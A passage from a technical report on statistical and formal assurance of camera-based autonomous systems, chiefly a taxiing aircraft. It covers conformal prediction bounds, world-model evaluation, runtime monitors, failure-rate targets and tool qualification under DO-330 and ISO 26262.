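For $a=0.1$, the rank is $20\times0.9=18$ and the bound is 1.4 degrees, about twice the average gap. For $a=0.05$, the rank is 19 and the bound is 3.2 degrees. For $a=0.01$, the rank would be 20, but there are only 19 gaps, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least $(1-a)/a$ runs, which is 19 for $a=0.05$, 99 for $a=0.01$ and 999 for $a=0.001$.

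If the new run comes from the same source as the other 19, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The method works because this gives the new gap at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 measured gaps.

That 90% is an average over all the samples of 19 runs that the team might have drawn. Some samples have unusually small gaps, which make the bound too low. With 19 runs and $a=0.1$, there is about an 8% chance that more than a fifth of future runs will exceed the bound. A safety case usually needs confidence in the particular bound it uses. The binomial formula from the coverage test gives that confidence if gaps above $b$ are counted as misses. For 3,000 runs and $a=0.001$, conformal prediction selects the third-largest gap as the bound. Two runs exceed it, so the binomial formula gives 95% confidence only that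 fewer than 0.21% of future runs will exceed it.

### When the bound stops applying

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means reordering the gaps, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs drawn from the same conditions satisfy it, but successive frames of a single run do not.

The test keeps one number per run because computing a separate bound for each image would require many more runs. A 16-second run has 16 images, so the 5% failure probability would have to be divided between 16 bounds. Each bound would then have to hold with 99.7% probability, which takes at least 319 runs instead of 19.

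A change of airport or season breaks the condition, so a bound from one airport in June does not cover faded markings elsewhere or low sun in January. Pooling data from two airports does not give a bound for each one. If a tenth of all runs take place at the second airport, a pooled 95% bound can hold even if the gap exceeds it on half of the runs there. The team needs a separate sample and bound for each airport and season that it wants its claim to cover.

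### From a bound to a margin in the proof

*Bridging Dimensions* shows how to put such a bound into a proof about a moving system. The controllers in the study took images as input and were too large to verify. Geng, Baldauf and their co-authors trained small controllers to imitate them using the exact state instead of an image, verified the small controllers, and added a margin for the difference between the small and original controllers. A generator joined to a perception network can take the small controller's place, since it also turns a state into a command.

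They measured the difference between the two controllers in two ways. For a path margin, they ran both from the same starting state and recorded the largest distance between the two paths. They then enlarged the small controller's reachable set by the conformal bound on that distance. For a command margin, they recorded the largest difference between the two controllers' commands during a run and widened the range of possible commands at every step of the proof.

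Geng and colleagues used three simulated control tasks and set $a$ at 5%. They divided the starting states into regions (64 for the pendulum, 72 for the mountain car and 625 for the cart pole) and sampled 60 runs in each. The rank is then 58, so the bound is the third-largest difference. They report 76,800 runs for the cart pole, although 60 runs in each of 625 regions would total 37,500.

For comparison, they also applied conformal prediction directly to the image controller's runs, without any proof. The table shows how many of the truly safe starting cells each method verified. A cell counted as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it reached the goal.

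| Task | Conformal prediction alone | Proof with path margin | Proof with command margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The path margin did best on every task. The command margin did worse on two tasks than using no proof, probably because the uncertainty it adds at every step accumulates. These results use several small controllers per task, each for its own part of the state space. With a single small controller for the pendulum, the command margin verified only 6% of the safe cells. A generator that matches the camera poorly in one part of the runway could have a similar effect if the team used one margin for the whole runway.

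A path margin is harder to interpret on a real aircraft. In the experiments, both controllers drove the same simulated vehicle, so any difference between the paths came from the controllers. On a runway, the paths would also differ because of wind, tyre slip and errors in the equations of motion. The margin would usefully cover these effects too, but a small path difference could mean that an image error and a motion error had cancelled out. The command margin isolates the effect of the images and leaves the accuracy of the equations of motion as a separate assumption.

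*Bridging Dimensions* claims in its theorems that, with 95% probability, the widened set contains every path that the image-based system can take from a region. The ranking argument supports only the weaker claim that a single path from a randomly chosen starting point stays inside the set with 95% probability. Suppose the difference is zero for 97% of starting points and enormous for the rest. In about 73% of samples of 60 runs, at most two runs would show an enormous difference. The bound would then be zero, and the widened set would omit 3% of the paths. The measured errors are consistent with the weaker claim. With the path margin, 2.1% of the mountain-car cells that passed verification were not truly safe.

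Geng and colleagues also chose the starting points uniformly at random, because they value the safety of each state equally. An aircraft's real starting points are not uniformly distributed, so the 95% would not be the share of real taxi runs that stay inside the set.

The method assumes that each state produces exactly one image, which is not true of a camera outdoors. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption by adding random noise to the state before generating the image. At the larger of two reported noise levels, the share of safe mountain-car cells verified with the path margin fell from 72.1% to 41.9%, while the share of verified cells that were truly safe hardly changed. The noise therefore made the method less useful but not noticeably less safe. The experiment did not include a constant error, such as the surveying error under Goal C.

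### Margins that depend on the state

A single margin for all states has to be large enough for the worst ones. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each. They also divide the permitted failure probability $a$ among the regions, giving $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that add up to $a$, so the probability that a run exceeds the bound in at least one region is at most $a$. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, chooses the region boundaries and the division of $a$.

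In their version of the mountain-car task, a network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel greyscale image. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, used 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds, and kept 2,000 for testing. They added up the widths of the ranges in which the car could be at each step, with a smaller total meaning a tighter proof.

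| Method | Total width | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best earlier method, with bounds that depend on time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Seven regions reduced the total by about a fifth but took five times as long, because the tool has to follow each possibility separately whenever the car might be in more than one region. The benefit was much smaller for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, where the total area fell from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 20.0 to 21.0 centimetres.

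The images were deliberately blurred to differ from those used to train the network. The runs that set the bounds were blurred too, so the result shows that conformal prediction can handle a network working outside its training conditions if the team measures the network under the new conditions. It does not show that a bound set on clear images would hold for blurred ones.

Regional bounds would suit the taxiing aircraft, whose estimates may well be worse near the runway's edge. However, the guarantee counts a run that never enters a region as a success for that region. If only 1% of runs go near the edge and the team allows a 1% failure probability for that region, the bound could fail on every one of those runs and the guarantee would still hold. The team should compute the edge bound from runs that entered the edge region and state the guarantee only for those runs.

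Geng, Waite and their co-authors bound the error of the network's estimate against the true state, without using a generator. They note that the validity of generative models as substitutes for the real environment "remains in question". A team with paired runs can also compute this bound from the same data. Suppose the network's position estimate is wrong by up to 1 metre on real images, and the gap between its outputs on real and generated images is also up to 1 metre. The team could then drop the generator and put the 1-metre error directly into the proof, which would be simpler and probably tighter. The generator is worth having only if the gap is clearly smaller than the error.

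### Whether realistic images predict matching behaviour

The MountainCar results for the latent-free generator showed that a slightly worse picture can lead to a much better match in behaviour. Oefinger and colleagues found a similar disagreement between picture quality and behaviour in driving video. They studied two world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), which are generators that predict how a scene changes after each action of the vehicle. They gave each model 400 short clips, each with a commanded manoeuvre such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then estimated the manoeuvre and the car's path from the generated video.

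| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Fréchet distance between sets of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Clips that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips that end within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
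| Longest run with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looks better on both visual measures, but Epona follows commands better on every measure. The reversal is not complete, because Oefinger and colleagues also class the Fréchet distance between paths as a measure of generation quality, and it favours Epona. The comparison is also weaker because the two models received their commands through different software, and because the network that estimates the paths is off by 0.77 metres on average on real clips. Two models are too few to show how often visual quality and command-following disagree, but a single clear case is enough to show that a team cannot infer one from the other.

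Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of five levels for deciding when a world model's verdict on a driving system may count as evidence.

| Level | What the developer may claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no safety claim | Scores for visual quality and consistency over time |
| L1, action-robust | The scene responds to the vehicle's actions | Tests that different commands lead to correspondingly different videos |
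| L2, envelope-declared | The verdict is valid under stated conditions and for a stated length of run | A description of the training conditions, a limit on the length of run, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at or beyond the limits are visible, and the developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused them | Known signs of such failures and a procedure for attributing them |
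| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, a good result in simulation predicts a good result on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next, and its test results count as assurance evidence only at L4. The emphasis on actions is there because developers train these models on videos of what human drivers chose to do, which contain few examples of the unusual manoeuvres that a faulty driving system might attempt. A team that tests such a system in the world model is therefore relying on the model where it has the least training data.

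Both models reached L1, but L1 requires only that a model show the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, which is one time in eight. Vista passed even though only 8% of its clips ended near the right place. Neither model satisfied L2. Oefinger and colleagues measured only how long the video follows the command, and did not compare the motion with that of a real car or test a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Even Epona's 3.2 seconds is a fifth of the 16 seconds the taxiing aircraft needs to reach the centre of the runway.

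They derived the levels from first principles and by analogy with conventional simulators, and acknowledge that they have not established that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also note that no general method exists yet for defining the limits at L2, and that L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce.

L4 is also too weak if the safety case has to state a failure rate. Suppose five versions of a driving system fail on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% of real runs, and on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect and the simulator ranks the versions correctly, but it understates every failure rate by half. Correlation is still a common measure. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Daza and colleagues that ran the same planning and control software in a driving simulator and on real roads,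 and correlated signals such as steering angle and lateral error. A safety case should report the size of the differences alongside the correlation.

### Artificial rain

Test tracks have the same problem, even without generated images. Some use sprinklers to expose real sensors to artificial rain, and engineers usually describe a test by the rainfall rate they set. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at two facilities. At one, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At the other, a setting of 175 produced 139. A generator's "heavy rain" setting is even less informative, because the rainfall in a generated image can't be measured with a gauge.

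Xia and colleagues therefore assess each path that a test might take through the spray. They compare the sizes and speeds of its drops with those in about 10,000 samples of natural rain to estimate which natural rainfall the path represents. They then check whether a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, responds as it did in 728 samples recorded in natural rain. The two paths they prefer, both within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, correspond to rainfall of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour. Combining the two checks is sensible and corresponds to collecting evidence for both Goal A and Goal B.

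The sensor's response is not enough by itself to show that artificial rain is realistic. They review an earlier experiment in which Choe and colleagues found that the number of laser points returned from a target was not sensitive to the intensity of the rain. A team that checked its artificial rain by counting points could therefore find good agreement with real rain even if the artificial rain was far too light.

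The same thing can happen in a paired image test. If a bright centreline dominates the picture, the network may steer correctly whether the rain is real, generated or absent. The team can check for this by also pairing the real wet images with generated dry ones. If the gaps are no larger than with generated wet images, the test cannot detect whether the generator draws rain properly. The bound on the gap remains valid, but it is not evidence that the generator covers rain.

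### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Real runs are expensive, and a team may have thousands of simulated runs for each real one. Control variates, a standard statistical technique, allow it to use both without assuming that the simulator is right. The team carries out $n$ real runs, repeats each of them in simulation under matched conditions, and adds $N$ further simulated runs. Let $Y$ be a result of a real run, such as the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline, and $X$ the same result in simulation. The estimate of the real average is

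$$\hat\mu=\bar Y_n-c\,\big(\bar X_n-\bar X_N\big),$$

where the bars denote averages and $c$ is a number the team chooses. Suppose 200 real runs have an average greatest distance of 1.30 metres, their simulated partners average 1.10 metres, and 20,000 further simulated runs average 1.00 metre. The simulation indicates that the 200 runs happened to take place in slightly harder conditions than usual. With $c=0.9$, the estimate becomes $1.30-0.9\times0.10=1.21$ metres.

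A constant error in the simulator cancels out, because it affects both simulated averages equally. More generally, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $c$, as long as the real and simulated runs sample the same mixture of operating conditions. This condition fails if the extra runs draw latent values evenly from $Z$ while real weather is mostly dry. The team should also choose $c$ using separate runs, because estimating it from the same data introduces a small bias.

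The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between paired results. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best choice of $c$ reduces the variance of the estimate from $\sigma_Y^2/n$ to

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the real results. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 paired runs are as informative as 278 real runs alone. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 110. Here correlation is the right measure, because the real runs correct the simulator's average error.

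Without real runs, there is no $\bar Y_n$ to correct and no way to measure $\rho$. Rare failures are a problem even with real runs. If none of the 200 real runs leaves the runway, the real results don't vary, so the data contain no correlation between real and simulated failures. The 20,000 simulated runs then add nothing to the estimate of the failure rate, and the 95% upper bound is 1.5%, the same as from the 200 real runs alone.

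## Adding up the evidence: a worked example

The coverage test bounds how many images lack a match, but an authority wants to know how often the aircraft will leave the runway. The example below shows how to get from the first figure to the second. Its measurements are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, but the failure-rate targets are real.

On each flight the aircraft taxis for 60 seconds under the network's control. The camera takes 20 frames a second, so a run has 1,200 frames. The team has a conditional certificate for 20 steering commands per second. This is a generous assumption, because the verifiable share of states shrank quickly at higher command rates in the study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues. The team has tested 3,000 independently chosen frames and found a match for every one, so it has 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of frames lack one.

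### From frames to runs

Summing the bound over a run gives $1{,}200\times0.001=1.2$. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this rules nothing out.

A better formula would not help, because aircraft with the same miss rate can differ greatly in how their misses are spread across runs. At 0.1% there are on average 1.2 misses per run, so every run could contain at least one. If frames were independent, about 70% of runs would contain at least one. If all the misses came from runs with oil on the lens, in which no frame has a match, only 0.1% of runs would be affected.

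Real misses probably come in clusters. At 5 metres per second the aircraft moves 25 centimetres between frames, and the light, the puddles and the dirt on the lens hardly change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the same pattern in other software, where it is known as failure clustering. A system's inputs follow a path, and a path that enters a region where the system fails tends to stay there for a while.

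The team should therefore count runs. If it records 300 complete runs and finds a match for every frame, the binomial bound $r$ on the share of runs with an unmatched frame is about 1%.

If one run had contained a miss, the bound would be 1.6%, whether the miss lasted for one frame or all 1,200.

Treating the 360,000 frames in those runs as independent can greatly understate the miss rate per frame. It gives an upper bound of $3/360{,}000$, or 0.0008%. But if 1% of runs had no matched frames at all, the true miss rate per frame would be 1%, which is 1,200 times that bound, and the team would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. Converting the bound back to a rate per run doesn't reveal the mistake, because multiplying by 1,200 frames gives 1% again.

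Runs can depend on each other too. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) accept a trip, a mission or a scenario as the unit of testing if the tester can justify the statistical assumptions for that unit. If the 300 runs took place on 30 days, and the day's weather decided whether the images matched, the sample would contain only 30 independent units and the bound would be 9.5%.

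More clean runs may not solve this problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify while doubting that successive results are independent. In their example, failure-free operation raised this confidence at first, but with any doubt about independence, the confidence eventually fell towards zero as the clean runs continued. A long clean record can also mean that easy conditions have persisted. Another 300 runs in the same sunny fortnight would therefore add much less evidence than 300 spread over a year.

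### Comparison with failure-rate targets

The aviation targets below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular, and the road figure from the original 2022 text of the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The last column uses the rule that it takes about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$.

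| Event | Target | Applies to | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major failure condition, such as a significant loss of safety margin | About $10^{-5}$ per flight hour | Transport-category airplanes | 300,000 |
| Hazardous failure condition, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ per flight hour | Transport-category airplanes | 30 million |
| Catastrophic failure condition, with multiple deaths | About $10^{-9}$ per flight hour | Transport-category airplanes | 3 billion |
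| Any fatality | $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation (indicative) | Fully automated road vehicles | 30 million |

Transport-category airplanes are mostly airliners and larger business jets, so these targets do not apply to the Cessna in the taxiing study. For an aircraft they do cover, the row to use depends on the severity of leaving the runway at taxiing speed. The Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities published a joint paper on that question, CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024). The example assumes that the event is major.

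The FAA normally divides the probability of a failure on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. If flights last an hour on average and include one automated taxi run, 1% per run becomes $10^{-2}$ per flight hour. If every unmatched run ends off the runway, that is 1,000 times the target for a major failure.

Demonstrating a failure rate of one per 100,000 flight hours by testing alone would take 300,000 flights without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flying. The FAA may accept a result within a factor of two of this target, which would reduce the number of flights to 150,000.

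The aviation and road figures also cover different things. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that $10^{-9}$ comes from an objective of at most one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The European road figure covers fatalities from every cause. If a manufacturer divided it among 100 causes in the same way, the limit for perception errors would be $10^{-9}$ per hour. The regulation bases its figure on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and lets manufacturers use other metrics if they can show that the risk is reasonable. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, so a manufacturer should check the figure in the current text.

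### Adding a runtime monitor

The comparison so far treats every unmatched run as an accident, which is much too pessimistic. When a frame lacks a match, the certificate no longer guarantees the steering command, but the command may still be correct. Even an incorrect command lasts only a twentieth of a second. If the aircraft is still in a verified cell when matched frames resume, the guarantee applies again from there.

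A runtime monitor reduces the risk further by stopping the aircraft when it recognises an unmatched image. If the certificate's assumptions hold, the aircraft can leave the runway only in a run with an unmatched frame, so

$$\Pr[\text{leaves the runway}]\ \le\ r\,m\,q .$$

Here $m$ is the probability that the monitor fails to stop the aircraft in time during such a run, and $q$ is the probability that the network then steers it off the runway. Without evidence about $q$, the team has to set it to 1. With $r$ at 1%, $m$ must then be at most 0.1% to reach $10^{-5}$.

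The 300 recorded runs provide no evidence about the miss rate $m$, because they contain no unmatched frames for the monitor to detect. $m$ could be 100%, which would leave the product at 1%. A better generator makes this problem worse, because unmatched frames become rarer.

The team therefore has to stage them, for example by soaking the runway, covering some of the markings, smearing the lens or taxiing towards a low sun. It must then check that the images lack a match, because otherwise the monitor should not react. If the monitor stops the aircraft in time in all 300 independent staged runs, $m$ is at most 1% and the product is $10^{-4}$.

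Dividing the problem in two greatly reduces the testing needed. About 950 ordinary runs and 950 staged ones, all successful, would bring the product down to $10^{-5}$, whereas reaching that figure without the division would take 300,000 runs.

But combining two 95% bounds gives only 90% confidence in general, because their chances of being wrong can add up. To have 95% confidence in both together, the team can use two 97.5% bounds, which raises the number of runs needed to about 1,170 of each kind.

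A larger uncertainty is whether the staged runs resemble the unmatched runs that will occur in service. Repeating the same staged runs would not resolve it. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the kinds of run that the team staged, but these make up only 80% of unmatched runs in service. The other 20% involve conditions nobody thought of, such as glare from new asphalt, and the monitor misses them all. Its miss rate in service is then 20.8%, and with $r$ at 1% the product is about 0.2%, roughly 20 times the figure from the staged tests.

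Some of the staged runs should also produce images close to the distance $d$ that the proof allows. A damp runway whose images lie just beyond $d$ is probably harder to recognise as unfamiliar than a runway under standing water.

The monitor is also hard to score. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so an assessor has to reconstruct it. Coverage is easier to score because the team can search for a match afterwards whether or not the aircraft stopped. To estimate how many stops were necessary, the team still has to reconstruct how the rest of each stopped run would have gone.

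The team should also record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed one. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that reaches 95% confidence through a long series of correct decisions and then makes one mistake. For the longest series they discuss, nearly $10^{12}$ decisions, an assessor who considered the type of error needed about $10^{13}$ further successes to regain that confidence, about 1,000 times as many as an assessor who ignored it. If the assessor could not rule out that the monitor was incapable of one type of error, no number of successes was enough. These are worst cases over all the prior beliefs that the assessor's evidence allows, but they show that a team that logs only "monitor error" can become much more confident in a monitor than the evidence justifies.

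### Whether such numbers belong in a safety case

Zhao and colleagues argue for using statistics. A team can test every scenario on its list and still not know the probability of a crash, because the list does not show how often each scenario occurs. Counting fixed faults doesn't help much either. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so removing many of them would hardly change the failure rate.

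The FAA has assigned numerical probabilities to system failures since 1982, but it intends them to supplement engineering judgement. It generally doesn't accept a quantitative analysis alone as showing that a failure is extremely improbable. It also distinguishes a failure, in which a component no longer works as intended, from an error, such as a design mistake. For complex systems it accepts development assurance, a planned process of finding and correcting errors, with the required rigour depending on how severe the effects could be. A network that misreads a wet runway may be running as its designers built it, in which case the misreading is an error rather than a failure. A critic could therefore object to comparing the network's miss rate with $10^{-5}$ at all.

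Zhao and colleagues warn that badly used statistical inference can be "dangerously misleading". Their own test of a simulator illustrates the risk. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. The simulator passes if the tester has 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other. At first the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. But when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. If the simulator also produces none, the two estimates match exactly, although the real rate could still be far above the target. Zhao and colleagues would therefore also require evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

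Another dispute concerns how much an assessor may believe before testing starts. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality, while conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million. The conservative method starts from a limited statement of prior belief and uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits it. The reduction in miles comes from the prior belief, and it disappears if the cars do badly. In an example with 43 fatalities, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

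In the taxiing example, the same method shows how much the required testing would depend on the assessor's initial confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that the aircraft leaves the runway on at most one run in a million. To become 95% sure that the rate is below one in 100,000, the assessor needs about 83,000 successful runs. With an initial confidence of 50%, the number is about 327,000. A safety case that reports only the final 95% would leave out the initial confidence, which is the assumption that matters most.

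The numbers are worth including because "extensively tested" could mean 300 runs or 300,000. But each should appear with its assumptions and the result if those assumptions fail. For the taxiing aircraft, the safety case could report $10^{-4}$ per run if the staged conditions are representative, and $2\times10^{-3}$ if a fifth of unmatched runs are of a kind the monitor never detects. A reader can then see that finding the missing conditions matters more than repeating the staged tests.

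### What the certificate contributes

If the network kept the aircraft on the runway in all 300 runs, the binomial formula also gives a 1% bound on the probability of leaving it. That calculation needs neither a generator nor a certificate, so at this sample size the certificate and the coverage test do not improve the bound.

The certificate becomes useful when the team adds the monitor. If the certificate's assumptions hold, only unmatched images can lead the aircraft off the runway, so the team can concentrate its staged tests on them, and some 2,000 runs could in principle replace 300,000. Without the certificate, the network might also fail on an ordinary image, and the monitor would have to detect every kind of mistake.

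It also saves work when the network changes. A record of failure-free driving is evidence only for the version that did the driving, but the evidence about pixel coverage still applies after retraining as long as nothing else changes. The team has to repeat the proof and check that the new network doesn't take the aircraft into states where coverage is worse.

The certificate also covers situations that 300 runs might miss, such as an aircraft starting near the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards. If the proof fails there, the team knows which starting states to investigate or exclude.

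Finally, the certificate can support an assessor's confidence before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses combining test results with other verification evidence, because some systems need a level of reliability that would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing to demonstrate. But unless other evidence makes up the difference, a certificate justifies a 90% prior only if the assessor is at least 90% confident in the adequacy claim. Salako and Zhao found that too little initial confidence can make testing futile when results may be correlated.

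## Controlling the generator during development and in service

An assessor who has to be 90% confident in the adequacy claim will ask how the team developed the generator, as well as how the generator scored in tests. A few thousand test images give little information about an object that appears in one image in 10,000, and the generator may fail to produce that object for the same reason that the perception network fails to recognise it.

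### Shared blind spots

Suppose a team photographs a runway only on days when nobody is working on it, and trains both the generator and the perception network on those photographs. The generator can't generate images of a maintenance truck, and the perception network's position estimate jumps whenever a truck hides the centreline. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but none of them contains a truck, so the proof succeeds despite this fault.

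The dangerous case is when the generator and the perception network both miss the same thing, such as the trucks. If only the perception network had missed them, the proof would probably have failed and the team would have found out. If only the generator had missed them, the certificate would have a gap, but the perception network might still handle trucks correctly. In the taxiing study, both networks concern the same runway, and Katz and colleagues did not test whether they share gaps.

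Training the two networks on separate data makes it less likely that both train without seeing a truck. If trucks appear in one of every 10,000 independent images, a training set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. If both networks share that set, the chance that neither sees a truck is also 37%. With two separate sets of 10,000, it falls to 14%. But the improvement disappears if both photography campaigns miss trucks for the same reason, for example because the airport grants access only when it has no maintenance planned.

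The transfer argument requires held-out images that could have contained a truck, so photographs from the same quiet days don't help. It doesn't strictly require the two networks to be independent of each other, because a held-out photograph of a truck counts as a miss however the team trained the generator.

| Separation | Shared faults it can remove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different frames from the same recordings | Memorised frames | Almost none |
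| Recordings from other dates, with other crews | Conditions that one campaign missed | A second campaign with its own position survey |
| Separate teams | Shared decisions about labels, cropping and which conditions exist | Duplicate staff and a written image specification |
| Separate organisations | Shared suppliers, data and deadlines | Contracts, confidentiality and slower repairs |
| Different architectures | Shared tendencies, such as losing small objects | A narrow choice, since verification tools accept few types of layer |

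For most teams, the second data-collection campaign is probably the best use of money, because changing the generator's architecture can't make up for training photographs that contain no trucks.

Two teams may share material in ways that are hard to notice, such as starting from the same pretrained model or filling gaps in their photographs with synthetic images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a team that needs extra data has already found a deficiency in its data set, and that a model working from the same data can reinforce that deficiency. Geng and colleagues deliberately give up some separation by training their generator to match the controller's behaviour. If the controller ignores trucks, the penalty on the controller's outputs does not push the generator to draw them.

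### Tool qualification for aircraft software

A generator used in a proof is a verification tool, and aviation already has a way of deciding how far to trust such tools. RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (DO-330, 2011) covers programs that help engineers develop, transform, test or analyse other software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, determines how demanding the qualification must be. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* explains that a tool must give at least as much confidence as the work it eliminates, reduces or automates.

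The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what an undetected tool error could do and on the design assurance level of the software, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (minor effects). TQL-1 is the most demanding. Rapita Systems gives these levels:

| Possible effect of a tool error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: inserts an error, because the tool's output is part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
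| Criterion 2: fails to detect an error, and the team uses the tool's output to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error but don't justify reducing any other work.

A generator used only for proof can't insert an error into the perception network, but it can cause one to be missed. If the proof merely adds to a full test programme, criterion 3 applies. In the worked example, the certificate helped to replace 300,000 test runs with about 2,000. Because this reduced other verification work, criterion 2 applies. The generator then needs TQL-5 at level C, the level for the major failure condition assumed in the example, and TQL-4 at level A.

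A generator that also produces training images is harder to classify, because the airborne software contains the weights trained on those images but not the images themselves. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that the criteria depend on how a tool error could affect the software. By that reasoning, criterion 1 is the safer choice, and the generator would need TQL-3 at level C and TQL-1 at level A.

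The team could avoid qualifying the tool by checking its output independently, but a proof that uses the same generator isn't an independent check. If the generator draws every view from too far to the right, a perception network trained on its images learns to compensate, and the proof then confirms the network's estimates. This could easily produce the cancelling faults described earlier.

According to FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, tools used to build a tool may also need qualification from TQL-1 to TQL-4 when nobody verifies the output of the underlying tool. In the taxiing study, the large convolutional generator was used to train the small one, so at level A both the large generator and the training software might need qualification. Verifying the small generator directly would probably take less work than qualifying everything that produced it.

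### Tool confidence levels for cars

ISO 26262-8, part of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, determines a tool confidence level differently, using two factors described in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*. Tool impact is TI1 if the developer can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to reveal one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the developer's confidence that other measures would prevent or catch the malfunction. A TI2 tool with low confidence in detection gets the most demanding level, TCL3.

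Both uses of a generator are rated TI2 for tool impact, so their confidence levels can differ only if their error-detection ratings differ. If the generator is used only in the proof, held-out photographs and track tests may reveal what it leaves out. If it also supplies training images, the proof is not a further check on those images, for the reason given above. The developer should then rate detection lower, which raises the required confidence level.

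IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, distinguishes tool classes more clearly. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, describes class T2 as tools that can fail to reveal defects, and class T3 as tools whose output can contribute "directly or indirectly" to executable code, including data. A generator of training images contributes to network weights, which are data, so it belongs in T3.

### Where tool qualification fits badly

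EL-Sayed lists validation among the qualification methods for ISO 26262. In validation, engineers test the tool against requirements that specify its behaviour. This works for a compiler because the programming language has a definition. But the team trained a generator because nobody could write a full specification of its behaviour, which would have to describe what a runway looks like in every permitted condition.

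Requirements can specify the generator's image size, its permitted inputs, and that the same input always produces the same output. A generator could meet all of these and never produce an image of a wet runway. The team can add the coverage premise as a requirement, but testing that requirement means running the coverage test. Qualification therefore can't replace the adequacy argument.

Another listed method, "increased confidence from use", is even weaker. A generator that omits wet runways may have contributed to 50 successful proofs, some of which may have succeeded because of the omission. Its history is useful only if someone has compared the proofs with how the vehicles later behaved.

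The sensible approach is to qualify the ordinary software and support the learned part with evidence under G5.8. The ordinary software consists of the image processing, the file handling and the verification tool, whose bugs could produce a false certificate.

### Keeping the proof and the measurements on the same generator

A project usually trains more than one generator. Katz and colleagues trained three, one convolutional and two small, and considered two latent regions. Their final proof covers only one of the six combinations of generator and region. A developer could easily put a coverage figure for one of the other five in the safety case by mistake.

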